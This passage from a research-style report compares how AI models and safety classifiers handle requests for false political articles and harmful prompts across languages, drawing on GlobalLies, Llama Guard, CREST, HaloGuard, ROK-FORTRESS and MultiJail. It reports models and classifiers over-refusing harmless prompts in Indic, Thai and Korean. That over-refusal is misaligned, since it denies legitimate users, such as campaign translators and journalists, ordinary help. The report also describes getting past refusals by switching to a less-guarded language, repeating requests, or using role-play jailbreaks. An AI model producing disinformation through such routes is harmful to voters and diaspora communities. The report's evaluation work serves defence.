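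The team could not read all 669,280 answers, so they also used Llama as the judge. On the original prompts, it had matched the human labels 89.9% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. This is limited evidence of its accuracy as a judge, because Llama had complied with more than 97% of the Nepali prompts, and a judge that marked all of those answers "complied" would have been right more than 97% of the time. A judge's mistakes can also make real differences look smaller. If it mislabels one answer in ten in each direction, true rates of 97% and 68% would appear as about 88% and 64%.

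The first two columns of figures below are averages across all countries. The last column lists the countries with the lowest and highest rates for all kinds of claim combined.

| Language | Claims about a country | Claims about a political figure | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 90.1% | 83.6% | 82.6% to 93.4% |
| Nepali | 81.1% | 77.6% | 73.0% to 87.3% |
| Arabic | 80.2% | 71.9% | 70.9% to 84.3% |
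| English | 77.4% | 57.5% | 63.4% to 83.3% |
| Igbo | 75.9% | 67.4% | 64.7% to 80.9% |
| Urdu | 73.9% | 65.9% | 60.2% to 78.8% |
| French | 70.3% | 48.5% | 55.7% to 74.9% |
| Farsi | 61.6% | 59.8% | 0% to 89.1% |

On the templated claims about countries, Llama complied less often in Igbo, Urdu, French and Farsi than in English, although human annotators had found it most cautious in English on the original prompts. Judging errors of the same size in every language could not have reversed the order, so either the judge was less accurate in some languages, as it was in Igbo on the original prompts, or the templates changed how the requests read. The 0% for one country in Farsi looks like a technical fault. Until native speakers label a sample of the new answers, the original prompts are better evidence for comparing languages and the templates for comparing countries.

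The column on politicians is more relevant to election stories. In English, Llama complied with claims about politicians roughly 20 points less often than with claims about countries. The gap was 22 points in French and below nine in every other language. English and French are the only two of the eight languages that Meta lists as supported. Llama's training seems to have made it somewhat less likely to comply with claims about named politicians in those two languages, with a much smaller effect in the others.

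### Requests about a host country

A campaign aimed at a diaspora often needs articles in one language about a country where most people speak another. The closest match among the original prompts is a request, in a language other than English, for an article on an American claim. Llama complied with more than 97% of requests on American claims in Nepali, producing false articles that Nepali speakers in the United States could read, compared with 68% in English.

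The templates allow a rougher comparison. Llama's lowest compliance rate for any country in Turkish was 82.6%, so it must have complied with Turkish requests about the United States at least 17 percentage points more often than with English ones. By the same reasoning, the gap was at least seven points in Nepali and five in Arabic. Llama probably complied with requests about the United States less often in French and Urdu than in English. Across the languages, it complied less often with requests about North America, Western Europe and Oceania, so its rates for the United States are likely to be near the bottom of each language's range, at about 56% in French and 60% in Urdu.

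None of these prompts began as a rumour among emigrants. A translated story about American tariffs is quite different from the work permit rumours that Chinese American influencers aimed at immigrants.

In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) asked models for deceptive tweets based on claims that Factchequeado and other fact-checkers had examined. GPT-4o complied with 87.8% of the Spanish requests and 88.1% of the English ones about the United States. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 55.4% in Spanish and 82.6% in English. Llama's lower rate in Spanish is the opposite of what one would expect from the human labels in GlobalLies.

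The Spanish and English claims were different, so the language may not have caused that gap. For example, models most often refused stories about public health, and one set may have contained more of them. Cuevas and colleagues also note that models that rarely refuse cannot differ much in refusal rate between languages. Their evidence suggests that Spanish speakers had no less protection than English speakers, but that GPT-4o provided little protection to either group.

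### What Llama Guard flagged

Khan and colleagues also ran three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on the filled-in templates. The table shows the share of requests that each flagged as unsafe.

| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 5.0% | 46.7% |
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 0.2% | 4.0% | 42.2% |
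| French | 1.5% | 8.3% | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 0.2% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

The researchers attribute the jump in the third generation mainly to a new defamation category. Even so, Llama Guard 3 let through more than half of the English prompts. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* reports that the model caught 94.3% of harmful English prompts in the company's own tests, but those tests covered the kinds of harm that Meta had trained it to recognise.

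Many false political stories fit none of its categories. Defamation covers false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation. The elections category covers false information about electoral systems and processes, such as when and where to vote. The Australian Electoral Commission's powers have a similar limit. The false claim in one GlobalLies prompt, that the number of full-time jobs fell throughout Joe Biden's presidency, fits neither category. The story that Mei Tan would close the weekend language schools is not about voting procedure, and it is debatable whether it injures her reputation or only loses her votes.

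Adding a misinformation category would not be enough. The researchers gave another classifier, Google's ShieldGemma, a written rule against demonstrably false claims, and it flagged 6% of the English prompts and none of the Igbo ones. A classifier cannot apply such a rule unless it can identify which claims are false. Meta warns that judging defamation and election content may require up-to-date facts, and recommends more complex systems where these harms matter most.

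Llama Guard 3 flagged more of the Arabic and Urdu prompts than the English ones, although Meta lists neither Arabic nor Urdu as supported. This does not show that it protects Urdu speakers better, because the published rates cover only requests for false articles. The 50.3% flag rate for Urdu could mean that the classifier is better at detecting false stories in Urdu or that it flags more Urdu requests of every kind. Suppose it flags 5% of requests for accurate articles in English. If it also flags 5% of them in Urdu, it works better in Urdu. If it flags 45% of them in Urdu, it can barely tell true stories from false ones and is mostly just stricter, which would hinder Urdu-speaking journalists.

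Khan and colleagues could have checked this with the 400 requests for accurate articles they had collected to test another safeguard. Models can be overcautious in a single language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of AI safety in South Asian languages, one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

The Igbo figure is easier to interpret because a classifier that flags 9.1% of requests for false articles misses about nine in ten of them, regardless of how many requests for accurate articles it flags.

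### Searching the web before writing

The 400 accurate requests were part of an experiment in which Llama could look for evidence. It worked in four steps.

1. Llama turned the request into a short search query.
2. A search service returned five documents, and the system removed any from a list of unreliable sources.
3. Llama read the documents and labelled the claim "factual" or "non-factual".
4. The system wrote the article only if the label was "factual".

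This check cut the share of false articles by up to 53%, but the benefit varied widely between languages and regions. The labels were most accurate for claims about the United States, particularly in English, Arabic and French. For other regions, the system often did best when the language matched the region, as with Nepali requests about Nepal, and did worse on combinations such as Turkish requests about Cameroon. Accuracy in Igbo was low across regions. An Arabic speaker in the United States might therefore benefit more from such a check than a Turkish speaker in Cameroon.

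The system also refused to write many of the accurate articles, although Llama had written nearly all of them without search. Its instructions offered no label for a claim that the documents neither supported nor contradicted, and it tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of falsehood. It would probably have stopped both the invented story about Mei Tan and an accurate report of something she had said at a community hall the night before.

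The 53% may be optimistic for new rumours, because the false claims came from fact-checking sites and a search could find the article that had refuted them. No such article exists on the day a rumour starts. In September 2021, a search in Chinese for Kenny Chiu's bill could have found the Ontario outlets repeating the false claim, and Llama might have used them as support.

Khan and colleagues ask whether AI models should write news articles at all. They suggest allowing it only for claims that reliable sources confirm, with wider access for verified journalists. A large newspaper could work under that rule, but a volunteer who writes a Nepali newsletter in Texas might have trouble proving that she is a journalist. She may also be the first to report the news in her community, in which case there may be no other source to confirm it.

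### From compliance to harm

A compliance rate of 97% does not mean that Nepali speakers receive more false articles than English speakers, because the study did not measure how often people request such articles, publish them or read them. It also did not measure how persuasive the articles were, and some may have been useless. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, about a quarter of the Slovak texts were in the wrong language, compared with 1% of the English ones.

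The higher refusal rate in English also protects English readers less than it appears to. If Llama refuses a request in English, an operator can send it in a language the model refuses less often, such as Nepali, and translate the article back. The operator can also repeat the request in English, because Llama's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The experiment did not measure how often repeated requests succeed, since the researchers recorded only one answer to each prompt.

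GlobalLies is more useful for finding the language in which a model's safeguards are weakest than for predicting who will be deceived. A company that sees its model refuse a request in English but fulfil it in Nepali has found a fault it can try to fix, whether or not anyone has exploited it yet.

The study did not test Chinese, Spanish, Hindi, Vietnamese or Korean, so its results don't directly apply to most of the diaspora audiences in the documented campaigns. Cuevas and colleagues covered Spanish and Hindi, but their Hindi claims came from India and did not concern a host country. An older audit of ten chatbots, NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025), found failure rates above 50% in Chinese and Russian. But NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted non-answers as failures along with false claims.

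## How safety classifiers err in languages other than English

In tests that include harmless text, some classifiers flag far more ordinary writing in certain languages than in English, and sometimes miss more abuse in those languages too. Llama Guard's results on false articles do not measure how often it would flag harmless requests.

### From 13 training languages to 100

Ideally, a developer would train a Hausa safety classifier on thousands of real Hausa requests labelled by Hausa speakers. Few such collections exist, so developers usually translate labelled English examples. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) translated its examples into only 12 other languages and relied on the protection carrying over to 87 more.

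The four-step method built on XLM-R, an existing language model trained on text in 100 languages. XLM-R turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, even in different languages. A classifier trained on dangerous requests in Hindi may therefore recognise the same requests in Marathi.

1. Bansal and Mishra translated a set of prompts into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's numbers for each language.
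2. Software grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. Hindi, Marathi and Urdu fell into one, and Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese into another.
3. The researchers chose 13 languages with plenty of available text, spread across the clusters.
4. They translated about 30,000 labelled examples into those languages and trained XLM-R to sort them into safe and unsafe.

The clusters helped. A version trained only on Hindi averaged an F1 score of 86.3 on Indic languages, compared with 82.7 for a version trained only on Chinese. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale up to 100. Training on Assamese instead of Hindi raised the Assamese score by less than a point.

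CREST's overall averages are similar in English (86.3) and Thai (84.7), which was not a training language. But four of the six tests contain only harmful items, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. The comparison between the two languages changes when those four are averaged separately from the two tests that also contain harmless items.

| Language | Average F1, harmful items only | Average F1, harmful and harmless items |
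|---|---|---|
| English | 88.7 | 81.7 |
| Marathi | 89.5 | 78.0 |
| Hausa | 88.4 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 90.0 | 74.2 |

CREST caught harmful items in Thai about as well as in English, but it scored more than seven points lower in Thai on tests that also included harmless items, most likely because it flags more harmless Thai. In one of these two mixed tests, half the requests are harmless, so flagging everything would score 66.7. CREST scored 68.6 on that test in Thai.

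Machine translation also produced both the training examples and the non-English tests, so CREST may do worse on sentences that Thai speakers write themselves. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this problem and point to a weaker result on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions tied to particular regions. The larger version of CREST scored 56.8 there, meaning it caught about 40% of them. An English-only classifier scored higher, so the questions were probably in English. If so, CREST had trouble with the local subject matter, not the language.

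### Translating only the harmful examples

HaloGuard, which Astroware AI released in July 2026, used training data in 46 languages. Its developers generated pairs of English requests, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a topic and much of their vocabulary. A request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators detect it. The pairs were meant to teach the classifier to judge what the user wanted instead of reacting to words such as "accelerant".

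*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an early version of its classifier treated any non-Latin script as a sign of danger because the developers had translated only the harmful half of the training examples. The classifier had seen harmful requests in Chinese but no harmless ones, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

The developers then translated both halves of each pair. This reduced the problem, but the released models still made many more errors in some language groups than in others.

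| Language group | Harmless flagged, smaller model | Harmful missed, smaller model | Harmless flagged, larger model | Harmful missed, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
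| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The developers compare these figures with an English false positive rate of 4.3%, but that rate comes from a different set of tests. In this table, the smaller model wrongly flags harmless text in Chinese, Japanese and Korean about as often as in English, so a non-Latin script alone does not explain the very high rates in the last two rows.

Astroware AI's published overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, an outside test that includes only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. The table's Indic and Southeast Asian rows therefore probably describe only Hindi and Thai. If so, the table provides no evidence about Tamil, Vietnamese or Tagalog.

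The developers blame HaloGuard's weaker results in Indic and Southeast Asian languages on a shortage of harmful training examples. Harmful requests made up 28.7% of the Indic examples and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones, compared with 45.4% in English. But the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and HaloGuard did much better in those languages. Something else must be at least partly responsible, such as the quality of the translations or how well the underlying model handled Hindi and Thai before this training.

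Poor translations can go unnoticed when nobody on a team reads the language. One translation model refused to translate a prompt and replied in Swahili, but an English-language filter missed the refusal, which entered the data as a harmless example. In an Amharic trial, an automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that the developers judged accurate by other means. They turned the checker off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. The table has no row for any African language. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, found that every family of classifiers it examined scored highest in English.

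A developer's list of supported languages is weak evidence of how well a classifier works in each of them. Tibetan, which Spamouflage used in its articles on the exile election, is missing from both CREST's 100 languages and HaloGuard's 46.

### Five systems in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested whether classifiers react to what a message does or to the words in it. It used published collections of short test sentences written or checked by native speakers. Some use the same word for opposite purposes. A slur might appear in both an attack and an affectionate remark between members of the group it targets, or a swear word might express hostility in one sentence and enthusiasm in another.

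For the main comparison, the researchers used two larger groups of sentences. One contained harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, including replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The other contained hateful statements without slurs, swear words or explicit insults. A system that relies on alarming words will tend to flag the harmless group and miss the hateful one.

They used a statistic called AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well each system separated the two groups. AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one hateful and one harmless sentence in which the system gives the hateful one the higher danger score. For example, if two hateful sentences score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the system ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not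 depend on where a company sets the threshold for blocking.

The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard and a classifier called PolyGuard. The researchers compared them with the individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. The systems did reliably worse than the people in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Selected results for the two strongest systems are below. The human score is the average of the annotators' accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones, and can be compared with AUC.

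| Language | Larger Qwen3Guard, AUC | PolyGuard, AUC | Native speakers | Harmless flagged by PolyGuard | Hateful missed by PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Mandarin | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| French | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 69.0% | 15.9% |
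| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 56.7% | 40.0% |

French was an exception because native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful, which lowered the human score. In Mandarin, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged only 23.0% of the harmless sentences but missed 24.3% of the hateful ones, while PolyGuard missed only 5.7%. A company choosing between them for Chinese-speaking users would have to decide whether it is worse to flag harmless posts or miss hateful ones.

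Using a larger model helped more in some languages than in others. Across nine of the languages, average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54. Many Hindi speakers type this way in informal messages, so a classifier that does well on standard Hindi script could still protect their chats poorly.

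The word list flagged none of the Hindi test sentences, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries were in a different script. Both kinds of error matter, since counting only the harmless sentences it wrongly flagged would make it appear to treat Hindi speakers perfectly.

Some measured differences between languages are noise. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, tests of 100 sentences in each would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst. PolyGuard flagged harmless text most often in Arabic, but the gap between languages was no larger than chance would produce. The gap in how often it missed hate speech was much larger than chance would produce.

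The study has two other limitations. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were built to judge requests to a chatbot, but many hateful sentences aren't requests. HaloGuard's developers consider a low danger score correct for a plain insult, because it doesn't ask the model to do anything harmful. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since all three researchers are connected to Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour in conversations. They tested none of its products and published their code and results.

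### What hate speech can show about political deception

Writers made the test sentences from templates, changing only the group or the insult. Each language had only about 20 templates for hate without offensive words. Error rates on such sentences cannot predict how often a classifier would miss a 600-word article about a candidate.

The results make it unlikely that these classifiers would do well on political deception. The false story that Mei Tan would close the weekend language schools contains no slur or threat, so a system that relies on alarming words would have almost nothing to detect. Fact-checkers, on the other hand, risk being wrongly flagged because they have to repeat a false claim to refute it. The small Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of replies that quoted or referred to hate speech in order to oppose it. A classifier trained to recognise well-known election rumours could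 plausibly make the same mistake with a Chinese-language correction, though the study did not test this.

A classifier that identified hate speech as accurately as native speakers do would still lack the outside facts needed to recognise a false story about a candidate.

### Who pays for over-blocking

Both chat models and separate classifiers over-block, meaning they stop harmless requests. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), models refused harmless prompts more often in Indic languages than in English in all 20 comparisons. Where refusal rates on harmful prompts differed significantly, they were sometimes higher in Indic languages and sometimes lower, so the extra refusals of harmless prompts did not consistently bring extra protection.

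The causes of wrongful refusals can vary by language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hateful text without the hatred. In Spanish, more than 30% of the texts that one Qwen model wrongly refused to rewrite contained swear words. In German, Korean and Chinese, the figure was 2% to 7% across models. Training a model to tolerate swear words might therefore help Spanish-speaking moderators but do little for Chinese-speaking ones.

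Many of the people whose harmless prompts are flagged would be doing useful work. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) lists translation among AI's benefits for election campaigns. It cites a report that AAPI Victory Alliance, an Asian American political group, used ChatGPT and Claude to reach speakers of languages such as Hindi and Tagalog. HaloGuard flagged more than 60% of the harmless prompts in its Indic test. Safety tests deliberately include harmless prompts that look suspicious, so the rate for ordinary campaign leaflets should be lower, but even a small fraction of that rate would be a serious nuisance to a volunteer with a hundred leaflets to translate.

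Voice translation is more controversial. In October 2023, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, revealed that the city had used AI to make automated phone calls in his voice in languages he does not speak. The calls promoted events such as job fairs and included no disclosure that AI had produced the voice. Adams said people had stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin (Izaguirre, 2023, *Eric Adams’ revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin*).

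New York City Mayor Eric Adams's office told StateScoop that the city's automated calls had reached almost 4 million New Yorkers since March 2022 (*NYC Mayor Eric Adams using AI to make robocalls in other languages*). The calls included just over 5,000 in Spanish, 250 in Yiddish, 160 in Mandarin, 89 in Cantonese and 23 in Haitian Creole.

Albert Fox Cahn, who ran a group that campaigns against surveillance, accused Adams of "making deep fakes of himself". He agreed that the city should make announcements in residents' own languages, but objected to convincing people that the mayor spoke them. At a press conference the next day, a reporter played an imitation of Adams's voice that he said had taken five minutes to make, and asked whether calls without a warning made it easier for others to use the voice for disinformation. According to the City of New York's *Transcript* (2023), Adams replied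 that any tool could be abused and that lawmakers should restrict the abuse. He said that other AI phone calls carried no warning either, and that his own calls reached residents whom the city had "historically locked out".

Adams had a good case for translating the calls, but not for leaving out the disclosure. A one-sentence disclosure at the start would have kept the call useful to a Cantonese speaker looking for work. The reporter's concern is especially relevant to immigrant communities, because a resident who believes the mayor speaks Mandarin has less reason to doubt a forged Mandarin call about voting.

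However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people considered even accurate content less accurate when it carried an AI label, although the label had little effect on persuasion or wider trust. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) likewise found that labels did not significantly change how persuasive political messages were overall. These experiments suggest that the city would have lost little by disclosing its use of AI, though neither tested a familiar politician's voice on the phone. They also suggest that a label would do little to stop a persuasive false message.

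Listeners sometimes know that they are hearing a translation. When India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, opened an AI summit in New Delhi in 2026, software dubbed his Hindi speech into Punjabi and other languages as he spoke, according to The Tribune's *Here's PM Modi speaking in Punjabi*. The audience in the hall could see him speaking Hindi, a clue that someone answering a phone call doesn't have.

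US state laws do not clearly restrict accurate dubbing. At least 29 states restrict AI in campaign advertisements, but most require a label only when an advertisement shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. It is debatable whether a faithful Mandarin dub of an English speech meets that description. Maryland and Texas ban realistic AI impersonations intended to deceive voters, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide for advertisers. Adams's calls promoted city events, so campaign advertising laws would probably not have applied to them.

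A classifier would struggle to apply these distinctions because New York's staff and the creator of the misleading Peter Dutton clip could have given the same instruction: make a politician's recording sound like fluent Mandarin.

### A million requests

False alarms make up an even larger share of flags when abuse is rarer than the one request in 100 assumed in the Mei Tan example. Suppose a company receives a million requests in each of two languages, and 1,000 in each are abusive. The classifier detects 80% of the abuse and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests in one language, but detects 50% and wrongly flags 5% in the other.

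| | 80% detection, 2% false positives | 50% detection, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests caught | 800 | 500 |
| Abusive requests missed | 200 | 500 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 19,980 | 49,950 |
| Total flags | 20,780 | 50,450 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3.8% | 1.0% |

If the company blocks every flagged request, it stops about 25 harmless requests for each abusive one in the first language and about 100 in the second. If it sends flagged requests to human reviewers who each check 200 a day, it needs about 104 days of one reviewer's work for the first language and about 252 for the second. It is also likely to have fewer reviewers for the second language, as platforms did for Spanish.

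To help distinguish abusive operators from ordinary users, a company could ignore single flags and investigate only accounts with many. If an operator sends 20 abusive requests, the better classifier will flag about 16 of them. An ordinary user who sends 20 harmless requests will receive fewer than 0.5 flags on average.

Safety classifiers work less well when their errors fall repeatedly on the same people. If a classifier reacts to a writing system or to words that a job requires, it could flag nearly every request from an exiled journalist who translates police documents, but few from an influence operator who asks for politely worded false stories.

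## ROK-FORTRESS and the design of multilingual safeguard tests

A model that treats Korean requests differently from English ones may be reacting to the language or to the country the requests discuss. A test that only translates its prompts keeps the country fixed, so it can measure only the effect of language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI data and testing company Scale AI and at South Korea's AI Safety Institute, varied the two separately. It used transcreation, which means rewriting a prompt so that its people, places and institutions belong to another country.

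### Four versions of each request

ROK-FORTRESS contains 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military or infrastructure information. Of these, 565 mention no particular country, and it tests them in English and Korean. It tests the other 670 in four versions.

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| American setting | Original request | Translation of the original |
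| Korean setting | Korean names and institutions, in English | Korean names and institutions, in Korean |

Korean-language requests with an American setting come closest to a diaspora case, because the resulting text would be about a host country and in the emigrants' own language. But ROK-FORTRESS is about threats to national security, and only 100 of its 1,235 requests concern disinformation or riots.

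Native Korean speakers adapted the requests by hand. They replaced names tied to the United States with Korean ones of similar role and scale, then translated the result back into English to check that they had kept the meaning. This took 30 to 60 minutes per task, including a harmless partner request and the scoring questions, compared with 10 to 25 minutes for plain translation.

ROK-FORTRESS scores how much harmful detail an answer contains, not just whether the model refused. Each request has up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the answer, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. A safe refusal scores 0. Any other answer is scored from 0 to 100 by the weighted share of questions that receive a yes. For example, if four questions have weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, and an answer receives a yes only on the question weighted 2 and one of those weighted 1, it scores 3 out of 7, or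 about 43. Three AI models judged each answer and decided by majority vote.

### Lower scores in Korean

Korean settings made the models' answers less harmful on average, although the researchers had expected them to slip past safeguards built around Western examples. The Korean language also lowered scores. On requests with no national setting, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean, and the average score fell by about 10 points. On requests with an American setting, 13 of the 14 did so. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered scores by a further 4 points or so on average. The models' overall scores ranged from 6 to 51, so the choice of model mattered much more than the language or the setting.

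The effect of switching to Korean sometimes depends on the setting. For K-EXAONE, a Korean model, the switch lowered the score by 7.7 points less when the setting was also Korean. Kanana 2, another Korean model, showed a similar effect of 7.0 points, but the other two Korean models did not. Testing K-EXAONE only on translated American requests would therefore have overestimated how much switching to Korean lowered its scores on requests about Korea.

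The averages also obscure many reversals. Changing the language changed whether a model complied in 1,048 cases. The model refused only the Korean version in 711 of these and only the English version in 336, which matters because an operator needs only one version that works.

Other researchers found the opposite for Korean. In CAGE, a test with AI-written prompts that Lee and colleagues cite, requests adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations. CAGE covers a broader range of harms and measures only whether an attack succeeded, so both results can be right.

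### Shorter answers, weaker judges and harmless requests

Korean answers to the harmful requests averaged 1,651 characters, compared with 3,574 for English ones. This matters because a longer answer has more room for harmful details and so can score higher. Some of the difference comes from the script, since Korean writes a whole syllable as one character. Even a faithful Korean translation of an English answer would be much shorter in characters. Lee and colleagues report that the Korean answers were longer in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

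ROK-FORTRESS also rescored the answers only on whether each contained any harmful detail, and the drop in Korean remained. This check is weaker than it looks because a short answer is also less likely to contain any harmful detail. Bilingual readers could resolve this by comparing how much information the answers in each language give.

The AI judges were less reliable in Korean too. The panel that best matched human scores on the original English requests had an F1 of 0.882 on those requests and 0.754 on the fully adapted Korean ones. ROK-FORTRESS used a different panel whose F1 varied less, between 0.783 and 0.864. When people scored a sample of 97 tasks, all five models tested still had lower scores in Korean. The difference was statistically significant for only two of them, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

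Refusals of the harmless partner requests are the best guide to whether the models were safer in Korean or just more reluctant.

| Version | Closed models: harmful refused | Closed models: harmless refused | Open models: harmful refused | Open models: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Korean, translated | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
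| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

When the researchers translated the requests into Korean, closed models' refusal rates rose by 4.7 percentage points for harmful requests and 4.3 points for harmless ones. Most of the added caution was therefore indiscriminate. Among answers that were not refusals, 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful detail in Korean, so refusals only partly explain why the Korean responses were less harmful.

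### Disguised requests and plain ones

Most of the harmful requests used jailbreak tactics, such as role-play or a fictional story, to get past a refusal. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had refined these requests against American models. A tactic that depends on English wording or pacing may fail after translation even if the model's safeguards are no better in Korean. A Korean-speaking attacker would refine the wording in Korean.

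To check this, Lee and colleagues reduced every request to one or two plain sentences. The models complied with 9.6% of these on average, and the overall gap between the languages shrank to about one point. That gap combines opposite results, since the closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while the five open models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often.

The plain requests are the better guide to political misuse, because the operators OpenAI caught mostly asked for comments, translations and edits in ordinary language, with no elaborate disguise. So the Korean results for open models, which operators can run on their own computers, support the older worry about safeguards outside English.

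### The MultiJail rerun

Lee and colleagues also reran MultiJail, a 2023 benchmark of translated harmful requests. Its creators had found that models gave unsafe answers much more often in languages with little training text. The rerun covered 13 models and ten languages and produced 81,900 prompt-answer pairs. The researchers describe the models as released in 2025 and 2026, but at least one, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024.

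The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in the lower-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the higher-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The gap varied greatly between models.

| Model | Unsafe rate in lower-resource languages minus higher-resource languages |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 points |
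| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 points |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 points |

The last three models account for the whole average gap. The mean difference across the other ten is slightly below zero. Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point, but they report a larger difference for Gemini 3 Pro.

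They report that a gap as large as the overall 2.3 points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. With tens of thousands of answers in each group, that figure would be far lower if the test had counted each answer separately, so they presumably used a coarser unit, such as an average per language. The small size of the gap is better evidence than the significance test that the gap has largely closed for frontier models.

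MultiJail has been public since 2023, so the gap may also have closed because developers trained on its prompts, deliberately or not. Testing the models on new Swahili requests would show whether they had learned to refuse this kind of harmful request or only the examples in MultiJail.

### Small gaps on MultiJail and large gaps on false articles

In GlobalLies, Llama 3.3 wrote false articles about the United States far more often in Nepali than in English. This result does not contradict the MultiJail rerun, because the two experiments differ in three ways.

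The tests used different models. GlobalLies mainly tested Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, both released in 2024. In the rerun, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 17.4 points, while the newer Llama 4 was 1.1 points safer in the lower-resource languages. The Llama models also differ in size, so age alone may not explain the difference, but results from 2024 are a poor basis for judging a 2026 model.

The harms also differ. MultiJail's requests are obviously harmful, so a model that understands Bengali can recognise them in Bengali. Better language skills will not enable it to judge whether a claim about tariffs or a minor candidate is false.

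Finally, the scoring differs. GlobalLies counted every requested article the model wrote as a failure, regardless of quality. The main Korean experiment counted harmful details, so a vague answer scored lower than a precise one. A model that wrote every requested article in Nepali, but too badly for anyone to publish, would have a compliance rate of 100% and a low score for usable harm.

No published experiment shows which difference matters most. To find out, researchers would need to run the GlobalLies prompts on the newer models from the MultiJail rerun and have native speakers score whether the model wrote the article and whether a reader would believe it.

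### What developers report by language

AI companies publish test results for new models in system cards or model cards. Some include results by language, though mostly for general harms. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of single harmful requests, with minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian.

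That is somewhat reassuring for Mandarin and Hindi speakers. However, the test produced so few failures overall that it could hardly show differences between languages, and the seven it covered do not include Spanish, Vietnamese or Tibetan. A test of false stories about local candidates would be harder in every language and could reveal gaps between them.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also introduced an election-integrity test that uses multi-turn conversations, which makes it more realistic than a test of single requests. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

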